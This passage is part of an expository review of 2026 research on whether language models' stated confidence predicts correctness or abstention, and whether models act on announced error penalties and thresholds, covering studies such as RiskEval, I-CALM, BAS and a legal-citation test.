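The AUROC for abstention is the probability that a randomly chosen answer the model keeps has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen answer it withdraws. If this is higher than the AUROC for correctness, stated confidence predicts whether the model will withdraw an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is correct.

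Model A from the 100-question example declines exactly the questions on which it is less confident, so its AUROC for abstention is 1. Its AUROC for correctness is 0.60, which gives a large gap of +0.40. Model B declines at random, so its AUROC for abstention is 0.50 on average and its gap is −0.10.

Kumaran tested four models without reasoning on SimpleQA and on science and technology questions from MMLU-Pro. Each model chose an answer and, in a separate query, stated its confidence in it. It then received the answer again and either gave it to a fictitious user or withdrew it and said "I don't know". Because the answer was fixed, switching to another option could not affect the comparison.

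| Test and model | AUROC for correctness: stated label / token probability | Abstained after a right / wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, Gemma 3 27B | 0.560 / 0.623 | 62.2% / 75.1% |
| SimpleQA, Gemma 4 31B | 0.533 / 0.660 | 14.1% / 16.9% |
| SimpleQA, GPT-4o | 0.587 / 0.742 | 65.1% / 84.6% |
| SimpleQA, Qwen 3 235B | 0.557 / 0.734 | 6.8% / 13.1% |
| MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 27B | 0.597 / 0.671 | 78.1% / 85.0% |
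| MMLU-Pro, Gemma 4 31B | 0.637 / 0.800 | 2.4% / 10.3% |
| MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o | 0.615 / 0.728 | 60.8% / 78.9% |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen 3 235B | 0.645 / 0.714 | 18.1% / 40.5% |

Token probabilities were the better predictor of correctness in every row. How much better they were is less certain, because *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reports an AUROC of 0.90 for GPT-4o's token probabilities on the same kind of SimpleQA questions. The models abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones, though the difference was less than 3 points for Gemma 4 on SimpleQA.

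The median decision–truth gap was +0.13 for the labels, ranging from +0.05 to +0.26. For numbers from 0 to 100, the median was +0.20, excluding Gemma 4 on MMLU-Pro because it stated 100 on more than 98% of questions. For scaled token probabilities, the median was +0.018, so the probabilities predicted abstention and correctness about equally well.

The prompt again warned that some questions had no correct answer. Kumaran therefore repeated the decision phase without the warning, and GPT-4o's abstention on SimpleQA fell from 72.2% to 34.6%. The median gaps hardly changed, at +0.16 for the labels, +0.20 for the numbers and +0.01 for token probabilities, so the warning doesn't account for the gap.

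### Two accounts of the gap

A positive gap doesn't prove that stated confidence measures something other than the chance of being right. Model A's confidence could be a real but crude estimate of that chance. A threshold on the estimate fully determines whether the model abstains, but whether a given answer is right also depends on many things the estimate misses.

Kumaran therefore considers two accounts of what a model states:

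- Stated confidence = evidence of correctness + noise
- Stated confidence = evidence of correctness + a separate readiness to stand by the answer

Under both accounts, the model abstains when the total is low. To tell the accounts apart, Kumaran used the scaled token probability as a proxy for the evidence of correctness. He fitted a straight line that predicts stated confidence from token probability, then subtracted the prediction from the stated confidence to get a residual. If answers with a token probability of 60% usually have a stated confidence of 70%, and one of them has a stated confidence of 50%, its residual is −20 points.

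Kumaran argues that if the first account is right, the residual is only noise and should predict neither correctness nor abstention. If the second is right, it should predict abstention but not correctness. The results for the labels fit the second account. The residual's median AUROC was 0.64 for abstention (0.67 in the supplement) and 0.49 for correctness. The reverse analysis subtracted the part of the token probability predicted by the labels, and the remainder had AUROCs of 0.63 for abstention and 0.69 for correctness. The two residuals differed clearly in how well they predicted correctness, but not reliably in how well they predicted abstention.

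But the first account can produce the same pattern if the noise affects the decision as well as the stated number. Suppose a model estimates its chance of being right, misjudges it by 15 percentage points in either direction, and abstains when its estimate is below 70%. Each row of the table represents 100 questions.

| Token probability | Stated confidence | Residual | Decision | Right answers |
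|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 45% | −15 | abstain | 60 |
| 60% | 75% | +15 | answer | 60 |
| 80% | 65% | −15 | abstain | 80 |
| 80% | 95% | +15 | answer | 80 |

The residual predicts abstention perfectly (AUROC 1) but correctness no better than chance (AUROC 0.5). Yet this model acts on a mistaken estimate of correctness, not on a separate willingness to stand by its answers. Such mistakes may be systematic. For example, a familiar name might make a model overrate its answer both when it states its confidence and when it decides whether to give the answer.

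In several of the eight combinations of model and test, the residual's AUROC for correctness was below 0.5, meaning that correct answers tended to have lower residuals. Kumaran takes this as evidence that stated confidence contains no information about correctness beyond what token probabilities provide. That seems right, but the mistaken estimates in the table don't contain any either. The subtraction itself could also push the AUROC below 0.5. If stated confidence and token probabilities share something unrelated to correctness, subtracting a multiple of the token probability can remove more information about correctness than stated confidence contained.

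The residual analysis therefore shows that some factor affects both a model's stated confidence and whether it abstains, and that this factor doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. The analysis can't determine whether the factor is a readiness to commit to an answer or an error in the model's estimate.

### Reasoning models

Kumaran also tested four reasoning models (Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, gpt-oss-120B and the reasoning mode of Qwen 3 235B) on SimpleQA, MMLU-Pro and two harder tests, one of which had no answer options. Accuracy ranged from 7% to 94%. The gap for stated confidence was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and test, with a median of +0.16.

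The comparison with token probabilities is weaker here. By the time a reasoning model writes its answer, it has often already settled on a choice, so the final probabilities may reflect little of its earlier uncertainty. On two of the tests, Kumaran therefore cut the reasoning off at 95% of its length and asked for the model's current answer. Suitable probabilities were available in only seven combinations, and stated confidence predicted correctness better in four of them. For Qwen on MMLU-Pro, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.70, against 0.54 for token probabilities. The advice to prefer token probabilities for finding errors therefore does not carry over to these models.

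The models also had their own reasoning in context both when they stated their confidence and when they decided whether to abstain. A phrase in that reasoning such as "this must be right" could have influenced both responses, which might explain part of the agreement between stated confidence and abstention.

### Signs of the decision inside Gemma

Kumaran trained two probes on Gemma 4 31B's activations immediately after its answer, before it had seen any prompt about abstaining. The probe predicting whether the answer was right reached an AUROC of 0.66, and the one predicting whether the model would later abstain reached 0.94. The AUROC for abstention was only 0.68 at the end of the question, before the model had seen the options.

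Gemma 3 27B gave similar results, with 0.64 for correctness and 0.95 for abstention. However, stated confidence and token probabilities combined predicted its abstention with an AUROC of only 0.65. Its stated confidence therefore lacked most of the information about whether it would abstain, so even if stated confidence does reflect readiness to commit, it does so poorly in this model.

Kumaran then tested whether a direction associated with stated confidence affects abstention. He subtracted the average activations for low stated confidence from those for high stated confidence to get a direction v. Because v overlapped with the direction for token probabilities, he removed the shared part:

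v′ = v − (v · u)u

where u is the direction for token probabilities, scaled to length 1. Pushing Gemma 4 towards low confidence along v′ raised abstention on 200 test questions. Pushing it the other way had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model abstained on only about 15% of the questions to begin with. The part of the token-probability direction that did not overlap with v also changed abstention.

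This test tells us more about stated confidence than the earlier steering experiment, because the direction came from the labels the model chose. It shows that something inside Gemma 4 associated with those labels can influence its decision. The written label itself may not influence the decision, and Kumaran doesn't claim that it does. He ran the test only on Gemma 4 because the directions for stated confidence and token probabilities in Gemma 3 were too similar to separate.

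### Token probabilities as evidence

The distinction between the two kinds of confidence depends partly on what token probabilities represent. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* without asking models to state their confidence. They asked models that accept images to make simple choices, such as which of two patches had the higher contrast, and measured the difference between the logits of the two answers.

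If that difference reflects noisy evidence, confidence should rise with the strength of the evidence when the model answers correctly and fall when it answers wrongly. Suppose the evidence has strength s in favour of the right answer, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The model chooses wrongly when the total falls below zero, and its confidence grows with the total's distance from zero. With s = 0, that distance averages 0.80 for both right and wrong choices. With s = 2, it averages 2.06 for right choices but only 0.37 for wrong ones, because the noise has to outweigh strong evidence and usually does so by a small margin.

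Kumaran and colleagues found this pattern in the logits for all but one combination of model and visual task. They also found it when Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B judged which of two cities was larger, although Qwen was right only 61.8% of the time. The pattern was incomplete for questions about blurred scenes with several objects, where the researchers had no accepted measure of the evidence to compare with the logits.

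In a further test, Qwen 2.5 7B first judged contrast with 92.2% accuracy. Kumaran and colleagues then told it to withdraw its answer unless it had at least a 60% chance of being right. The model withdrew 87.7% of its answers, and 99.95% of those it kept were right. The difference between the logits predicted these decisions with an AUROC of 0.840 and correctness with an AUROC of 0.907. These figures imply a decision–truth gap of about −0.07, consistent with the small gaps for token probabilities in the June study.

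Kumaran and colleagues call the abstention near-optimal. That is a fair description of which answers the model withdrew, but it withdrew too many. Of the withdrawn answers, 91.2% were right, far above the 60% threshold. A 60% threshold corresponds to gaining 1 point for a right answer, losing 1.5 for a wrong one and scoring 0 for abstaining. Under that scoring, keeping every answer would have earned about 80.5 points per 100 questions, while the model's choices earned about 12.3.

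These results support treating token probabilities as evidence about the answer, at least in simple tasks. The models in this study never stated a confidence percentage, so the results don't show whether such a percentage reflects a model's readiness to stand by its answer.

### If a percentage reports readiness to answer

If Kumaran is right, a stated confidence of 90% is better evidence that the model will keep its answer than that the answer is correct. Asking the model "How sure are you?" and then "Do you want to withdraw that?" would then provide little independent confirmation, because both replies would partly reflect the same tendency to keep or withdraw the answer. A company that hid answers with low stated confidence would tend to hide those the model was already likely to withdraw, and confident errors would still reach users.

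Readiness to answer would not by itself explain why the percentages are too high, because the decision–truth gap uses AUROC, which depends only on the order of the values. A model could have a large gap and still be underconfident if its stated confidence was 20% for answers it would keep and 10% for answers it would withdraw. Imitation of human writing and later training may still explain the inflated percentages.

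A critic could reply that stated confidence is an estimate of correctness, though a poor one, and that it is reasonable for the model to act on it. Kumaran partly accepts this, writing that stated confidence still carries some information about correctness and that a subjective estimate needn't be accurate to count as confidence. The distinction makes little difference to someone deciding whether to trust a single answer. It matters more to developers, who would need to improve the model's estimates of its own correctness if the critic is right, or separate its stated confidence from its tendency to answer if not.

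A critic could also object that stated confidence and abstention may agree only because they are measured in similar ways. Both queries show the model its finished answer and ask it to judge that answer, while the token probability is measured as the model chooses its answer. A fairer comparison would use P(True), a token probability that also rates a finished answer. If P(True) predicted abstention better than the answer's token probability by the same margin, the advantage would come from judging a finished answer and not from stating confidence.

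The main results also come from one research group. Kumaran, of Google DeepMind, is the first author of all three papers. The June study covers more models, prompts and tests than the first but keeps the same basic design. The earlier experiments by Liu and colleagues and by Mazzaccara and colleagues gave mixed evidence on whether models abstain more often when they state low confidence, and neither measured the decision–truth gap. An independent team would need to repeat the comparison with its own questions and prompts.

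A more direct test of the readiness account would be to change the penalty for a wrong answer after the model has chosen its answer. Raising the penalty should make the model less ready to stand by the answer, but should not change its estimate of the chance that the answer is right.

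## Whether models act on their stated confidence when errors are costly

A model that states 60% confidence in an answer should usually give it when the penalty for a mistake is small and abstain when the penalty is large. Several studies from 2026 test this by putting a scoring rule in the prompt, varying the penalty for errors, and recording which questions the model still answers.

### Penalties from 0.1 to 100

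In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with a method they call RiskEval. They told the models that a right answer would earn one point, an abstention would earn nothing, and a wrong answer would lose between 0.1 and 100 points. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The models had to either give their best answer with a numerical confidence or reply "ABSTAIN".

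A penalty of λ makes λ/(1 + λ) the answer threshold, as derived earlier. RiskEval compares what the model did with what it would have done by applying that threshold to its own stated confidence, c:

policy consistency = share of questions on which the two decisions match

normalised regret = |c − λ/(1 + λ)| when they differ, and 0 when they match

With a penalty of 10, the threshold for answering is 10/11, or 91%. Suppose GPT-5-mini states 67% confidence, its average on Humanity's Last Exam at penalties of 10 or more. If that confidence is accurate, answering has an expected score of 0.67 − 0.33 × 10 = −2.63, so the model should abstain. If it answers anyway, it acts inconsistently with its stated confidence and loses an expected 2.63 points compared with abstaining. Dividing this loss by 1 + λ, here 11, puts results from different penalties on one scale and gives a normalised regret of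 0.24, equal to the gap between 67% and 91%.

The table shows results for six of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. The last two columns give the score per question, also divided by 1 + λ. The first of these uses the model's own decisions, and the second applies the threshold to its stated confidence.

| Model | Stated confidence | ECE | Policy consistency | Score, own decisions | Score, threshold applied |
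|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.670 | 0.580 | 0.256 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.506 | 0.479 | 0.192 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.888 | 0.499 | 0.403 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.847 | 0.726 | 0.619 | −0.775 | −0.462 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 0.761 | 0.474 | 0.119 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Qwen3-Next, thinking | 0.935 | 0.816 | 0.492 | −0.790 | −0.369 |

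GPT-5-mini acted as its stated confidence implied on only about a quarter of the questions. At a penalty of exactly 10, its score of −0.537 would mean losing 5.9 points per question, and applying the threshold would cut the loss to about 1 point. The threshold improved the scores of all ten models, but none reached zero, the score for always abstaining. GPT-5-nano came closest because its stated confidence was so low that the threshold removed nearly all its answers.

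Wang and colleagues report that abstention barely rose with the penalty for wrong answers, and they conclude that models can often express their uncertainty accurately but fail to use it. On Humanity's Last Exam, however, the ten models' stated confidence was badly wrong, with an expected calibration error between 0.47 and 0.85. A model that acted on it would still have answered far too often.

The results for GPQA Diamond support the conclusion better. At penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano both had an ECE of 0.089, so their stated confidence was reasonably well calibrated. But GPT-5-nano's decisions matched its confidence on only 0.5% of the questions. Its stated confidence averaged 67.5%, far below the threshold for answering, yet it answered almost every question and scored −0.274. GPT-5-mini scored −0.181, but would have scored 0.007 if it had acted on its stated confidence.

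Overconfidence raises policy consistency, so the measure needs careful interpretation. A model that states 100% confidence and answers every question is perfectly consistent and has no regret, however many answers are wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest consistency of the ten models but the worst score when the threshold was applied to its stated confidence. Underconfidence lowers consistency. On the school mathematics problems, GPT-5-nano was right more often than its stated confidence implied, and applying the threshold to that confidence lowered its score slightly.

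The stated confidence itself stayed almost the same as the penalty rose, as it should. The failure was in the decision.

The prompt might be partly responsible, because it asked for the model's "best answer", much like the best-guess prompt used by Zeng and colleagues. Wang and colleagues therefore tried a second version, which told the models to use their confidence to decide and to abstain if they were not confident enough, but it made hardly any difference. Neither version stated the threshold, so a model had to work out that answering requires 91% confidence when the penalty is 10.

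### Thresholds stated outright

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, the newest of these studies, removes that difficulty by using the wording Kalai and colleagues proposed. The prompt tells the model to abstain if its probability of being correct is below, say, 75%, and adds that an abstention counts as 75% correct. Thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% are equivalent to penalties of 1, 3 and 9. The main test covered twelve open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, from three stages of post-training in four model families.

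In half of the runs, the prompt included an extra line telling the model to reply with either just its answer or "I abstain". The table shows the share of 500 trivia questions on which the models abstained.

| Model | Threshold only: 50% / 75% / 90% | With the "I abstain" line: 50% / 75% / 90% |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 80 / 70 / 68 | 97 / 97 / 98 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 8 / 4 / 3 | 82 / 76 / 78 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 5 / 6 / 5 | 95 / 94 / 94 |
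| SmolLM3 3B | 12 / 10 / 8 | 92 / 93 / 94 |
| Average of all twelve versions | 24 / 20 / 19 | 93 / 91 / 92 |

The extra line raised average abstention from 20% to 91% at the middle threshold. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 points with the line and by 5.5 points without it, although a stricter threshold should never make a model answer more.

Individual decisions were also inconsistent. Without the line, the models reversed themselves on an average of 13.5% of the questions, for example by declining to answer at one threshold and then answering at a higher one. For one version of OLMo 3, the figure was about 40%. A model acting on a fixed estimate of its chance of being right could not produce this pattern, though the threshold in the prompt could conceivably change the estimate.

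The flat rates in the right-hand column are weaker evidence than they look, because a model that already abstains on 93% of questions has little room to abstain more. OLMo 3 declined 483 of the 500 questions at the lowest threshold, and when forced to answer those, it got 32% right. If it assigned nearly every answer less than an even chance of being correct, it was following the rule. But other models had plenty of room to abstain more, and their rates also barely changed. With the extra line, Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) abstained on 38% of the questions at the lowest threshold and 41% at the highest, and Mistral 7B abstained on 50% at both.

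The models may be able to apply a threshold but unable to estimate how likely they are to be right, so the study gave them the probability. It showed a model its own answer to a question, stated that the answer had, for example, a 70% chance of being correct, and asked whether to give it under the rule. At 70%, the model should give the answer when the threshold is 50% and withhold it when the threshold is 90%. For stated chances between these two thresholds, the study measured how much less likely the model was to give the answer at the higher one, then subtracted any change in cases where the threshold should have made no difference. A model that follows the rule perfectly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. The twelve versions averaged 0.037.

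The smaller models did better (0.182) when the prompt contained only the numbers and no question. Two larger models, Qwen3 14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 on the version with a question. But when these two had to judge their own answers with no probability supplied, raising the threshold changed their abstention by only about 3 points, so being able to apply a rule to a given number is evidently not enough for a model to apply it to its own confidence.

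The study confirms RiskEval's main finding in different models and with an explicit threshold. All twelve versions scored below zero at the middle threshold, and their stated confidence had little to do with whether they answered. They answered only about 6 percentage points more often when their stated confidence was above the threshold than when it was below, and that difference disappeared when a simple text-matching rule graded the answers.

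A single line about the format of the reply was enough to make small open models decline almost everything. This doesn't confirm Wang and colleagues' explanation that models have a deep tendency to answer which prompts can't easily override. The line allowed only two kinds of reply, and merely mentioning the word "ABSTAIN", as RiskEval did, is probably not enough to have the same effect. How often a model abstains is separate from whether it responds to the consequences of an error, so a high abstention rate can easily be mistaken for caution about the stakes.

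The strongest models may do somewhat better. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* notes that the four frontier models tested by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as the stated threshold rose, though they still scored worse than if they had always abstained.

### Why confidence can still predict abstention

These results are compatible with those of Kumaran and colleagues, who found that models abstain more often when their confidence is low. Kumaran and colleagues compared different answers at the same stakes, while the studies above compared the same questions at different stakes. A model can consistently decline its least certain answers without changing its confidence threshold when the stakes change.

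Suppose a model is asked 100 questions, states a confidence of 95%, 80%, 65%, 50% and 35% on 20 each, and always declines only those at 35%.

| Penalty | Answer threshold | Should decline | Does decline | Policy consistency | AUROC for abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20 | 20 | 100% | 1 |
| 3 | 75% | 60 | 20 | 60% | 1 |
| 10 | 91% | 80 | 20 | 40% | 1 |

In every row, the model's confidence perfectly predicts which questions it declines, because every answer it keeps has higher confidence than any it withholds. The same behaviour looks sensible at a penalty of 1 and reckless at 10. An experiment with a single prompt would show that confidence drives abstention, while one like RiskEval would show that the model ignores risk.

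Real models fall between these extremes. GPT-4o shifted its abstention threshold in response to Kumaran and colleagues' instructions, but by less than they specified. Unlike RiskEval's prompts, theirs urged caution, which produced enough abstentions to study. Most models in RiskEval abstained too rarely to provide much evidence about the role of confidence.

### Announced payoffs that changed behaviour

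*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that models do respond when the scoring rule rewards them for saying "I don't know". RiskEval gave every abstention zero points and varied the penalty for wrong answers. *I-CALM* kept the score at +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the reward that the prompt promised for abstaining.

If "I don't know" earns γ points, answering pays when p − (1 − p) is at least γ, so the answer threshold is (1 + γ)/2. The table gives the results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, 14,267 questions about people and works, many of them obscure. (The appendix gives the model's identifier as that of GPT-5.5, so it isn't certain which model this was.)

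| Reward for "I don't know" | Answer threshold | Coverage | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 50% | 84.8% | 48.6% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 68.8% | 41.6% |
| 0.4 | 70% | 68.9% | 41.8% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 68.2% | 41.8% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 64.8% | 40.0% |

Coverage fell by 16 points when the smallest reward for abstaining was introduced. It fell by only 4 more when that reward was quadrupled, which raises the threshold from 60% to 90%. The reward apparently worked mainly as a signal that abstaining was acceptable, with its size mattering little. This fits the results for small open models, whose prompts rewarded abstention at every threshold.

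The extra abstentions were mostly well chosen. Zong and colleagues checked this by making the model give its best guess after each "I don't know". Without a reward, it withheld 25% of its wrong answers and 4% of its right ones. With a reward of 0.4, it withheld 48% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones.

The full method, I-CALM, also adds five general principles to the prompt, such as not making assumptions without evidence. With a reward of 0.4 for abstaining, this lowered coverage to 56.4% and the share of answers that were wrong to 35.5%. From these figures, the model would have earned about 0.08 points per question under that scoring rule with the prompt that offered no reward, 0.24 with the reward, and 0.34 with both the reward and the principles. Always answering "I don't know" would have earned 0.40. The payoffs made the model abstain more often, but still far too rarely given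 that it got about half the questions wrong.

Asking for a confidence figure also affected abstention. When Zong and colleagues dropped that request from the full prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 25% of the questions instead of 56%, and it was worse at choosing which to leave unanswered. Writing down a number may give the model a way to express doubt without refusing. Whatever the reason, an experiment that asks for both in one reply doesn't measure how the model would abstain if it weren't asked for a number.

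### Scoring confidence by the decisions it supports

If models won't act on their stated confidence, a program can do it for them by hiding every answer below a cut-off. The best cut-off depends on the cost of an error, which differs from user to user. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, propose a measure, the Behavioral Alignment Score, that averages over all of them. For an answer with stated confidence s, the score is

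s, if the answer is right

s + ln(1 − s), if the answer is wrong

The formula comes from the same scoring rule as before. With an answer threshold of t, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses t/(1 − t). A program that follows the stated confidence gives the answer whenever t is at most s, and gets zero for hiding it at any higher threshold. Adding up the points over thresholds from 0 to s gives s for a right answer. For a wrong one, it gives

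−∫₀ˢ t/(1 − t) dt = s + ln(1 − s)

A wrong answer at 95% confidence therefore scores 0.95 + ln(0.05) = 0.95 − 3.00 = −2.05. The penalty grows quickly near certainty.

| Stated confidence | Score if right | Score if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| 70% | 0.70 | −0.50 |
| 95% | 0.95 | −2.05 |
| 99% | 0.99 | −3.62 |

If an answer's true chance of being right is p, the expected score is s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s), which is highest when s = p. Like the Brier score, this measure gives a model no reason to exaggerate or understate its confidence. In the earlier 100-question example, the model is right on 70% of the answers it gives at 95% confidence and 50% of those it gives at 70%. It scores 0.07, but would score 0.26 if it stated 70% and 50% confidence instead.

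Wu and colleagues tested twelve models. All of them scored above zero on a set of medical exam questions, from 0.39 to 0.76, and below zero on SimpleQA, from −0.48 for DeepSeek-R1 to −3.86 for GPT-4o mini. On SimpleQA, anyone who relied on the models' stated confidence across the whole range of thresholds would have done better to ignore the models. Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral's medium-sized model scored −2.97 and −1.26 on SimpleQA, despite having almost the same ECE (0.681 and 0.688). Llama gave more of its wrong answers with confidence close to 100%.

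The drawback of that sensitivity is that a wrong answer given with 100% confidence would score minus infinity, so researchers have to replace 100% with a slightly lower number. A single error loses 3.6 points if they use 99% and 5.9 if they use 99.9%. This choice could greatly affect the results for models that often claim complete certainty.

The Behavioral Alignment Score complements policy consistency by measuring how useful a model's stated confidence would be to somebody else. Despite its name, it doesn't measure what the model does, because the experimenters required an answer to every question and applied the cut-offs when calculating the score. The three models in the earlier example state the same confidence, so they would all get the same score even though they decline different questions.

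### Cut-offs applied from outside

Graded answers can be used to correct overconfident percentages before a program applies a cut-off to them. Wu and colleagues used isotonic regression, which replaces each stated value with the accuracy measured at that level, while ensuring that a higher stated value never gets a lower corrected value. On SimpleQA, this reduced Llama 3.3's ECE from 0.681 to 0.015 and raised its Behavioral Alignment Score from −2.97 to 0.02.

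Llama answered 19.4% of the questions correctly, and a forecaster who stated 19.4% confidence every time would match its corrected score of about 0.02. The correction removed the harm done by inflated confidence, but the corrected confidence barely distinguished Llama's right answers from its wrong ones.

Where stated confidence does contain such information, applying an external confidence cut-off can give a lower error rate than letting the model decide when to answer, though not always. Zong and colleagues compared the two at equal coverage. For GPT-5 mini, 32.3% of the answers that passed the cut-off were wrong, compared with 35.5% of those the model chose to give under I-CALM. For Llama 3 8B, the cut-off did worse, with 57.1% wrong compared with 51.5%.

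A cut-off also needs graded questions like those users will ask. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* made a similar correction to P(True), the probability a model assigns to its finished answer being correct, and then applied a cut-off. When the correction used labels from the test questions themselves, the cut-off clearly beat the "I abstain" line at a 50% threshold. It let through answers to 46% of the questions, and 71% of those answers were correct. At a 75% threshold there was no clear difference. When the correction came from TriviaQA and the test questions from PopQA, the cut-off at 75% let through too many answers and scored worse than never answering. A correction from PopQA only made the cut-off too cautious on TriviaQA.

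The score also depended on the number of graded examples. For OLMo 3 at the 75% threshold, one version of the score was below zero with 100 examples and just above zero with 200.

### A missing legal authority

Lawyers who rely on a model may get no warning of an error from either its decision to answer or its stated confidence, and courts have sanctioned lawyers for citing cases that don't exist or don't support the point at issue. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) used CaseHOLD, a test in which a model reads a passage from a US court opinion and picks the holding (legal ruling) for which the court cited an earlier case. Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case in about 31% of the items and added the option "none of the listed holdings" to all of them.

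In a pilot with 1,000 test items, GPT-6 Luna had to answer and state its confidence from 0 to 100. When the correct holding was missing from the options, it still chose one of the others in 60% of cases, with an average confidence of 91%. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.29. In the main study, which didn't ask for confidence, it chose a wrong holding in 67% of such cases, so asking for confidence did little to prevent these errors.

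GPT-6 Luna failed differently from GPT-5-nano, which stated moderate confidence on the science questions and answered regardless. Luna's decisions matched its stated confidence, but that confidence was wrong. At 91% confidence, a model should answer unless the penalty for a wrong answer is at least about ten times the reward for a right one, so tying Luna's decisions more closely to its confidence would not have helped at lower penalties.

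Demir reports that a cut-off at 90% removed many wrong choices, but finding such a cut-off requires labelled data. The test also measures only whether a model notices that the right option is missing, not how GPT-6 Luna would behave if it had to write the citation itself. The prompt never mentioned the consequences of an error.

A second model can provide a check that doesn't depend on the first one's confidence. On its own, Gemini 3.8 Flash chose a wrong holding in 18.4% of the items. That share fell to 9.4% when Demir accepted its choice only if it matched that of a cheaper model built to return a probability for each option. But the share of items sent for human review even though the right holding was listed rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. Whether the check is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary review, and Demir knows of no estimate for legal research.

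### Training a model to abstain

Since prompts move the threshold so little, training is an alternative. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 2,276 trivia questions, each with examples of when to answer at thresholds of 50% and 90%. The trained model answered 31% of the test questions at the 50% threshold and none at 90%, as intended. But at 30%, which was not used in training, it answered only 17%, when it should have answered more than at 50% because the threshold was lower.

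A later version trained on four thresholds did better. It answered 64% of the questions at a threshold of 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%, and was almost always consistent from one threshold to the next. However, adding an instruction to keep the reply to a few words raised the share it answered at the 75% threshold from 5% to 93%. The instruction had the same effect on the model trained on two thresholds.

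The same experiment worked better with Qwen2.5 7B, and the trained model scored above zero at a threshold it had not been trained on. Training a separate copy for each penalty may work better than training one model to read the penalty from the prompt. According to the study, *Honesty over Accuracy* found that such copies beat an external cut-off when the penalty was high.

It is still an open question whether training a model to abstain also improves the confidence it states. The experiments with OLMo 3 and Qwen2.5 trained abstention and stated confidence in separate copies, so they don't show whether improving one improves the other. The confidence training had mixed results. Two of the three OLMo 3 copies learned to state 29% on nearly every answer, which reduced their overconfidence but made the number useless for judging which answers were more likely to be correct. Qwen2.5 learned to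 use 14 different values, and abstaining when the value fell below a cut-off earned a positive score.

Demir provides the closest evidence. After fine-tuning on 10,000 legal items, some with "none" as the correct option, Qwen3 8B's expected calibration error fell from 0.504 to 0.023. But Demir calculated this error from the probabilities of the option letters and never asked the fine-tuned model to state its confidence. Stated confidence often differs from token probabilities, so the improvement may not carry over to it. The training also didn't make the model more cautious. When the correct holding was among the options, the model wrongly chose "none" on 7% of items, down from 58%, but when the correct holding was missing, it chose a wrong one on 38%, up from 22%.

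Abstention training at a single threshold may also do little to improve stated confidence. If the threshold is 50%, a model should give both an answer with a 55% chance of being right and one with a 95% chance, so the training gives it no reason to state different confidence in them. Training on many thresholds provides more information, because the highest threshold at which a model should still answer is its chance of being right. Even then, a model might learn that chance well enough to decide correctly but keep writing "95%", so an experiment would have to ask for its stated confidence before and after the training.
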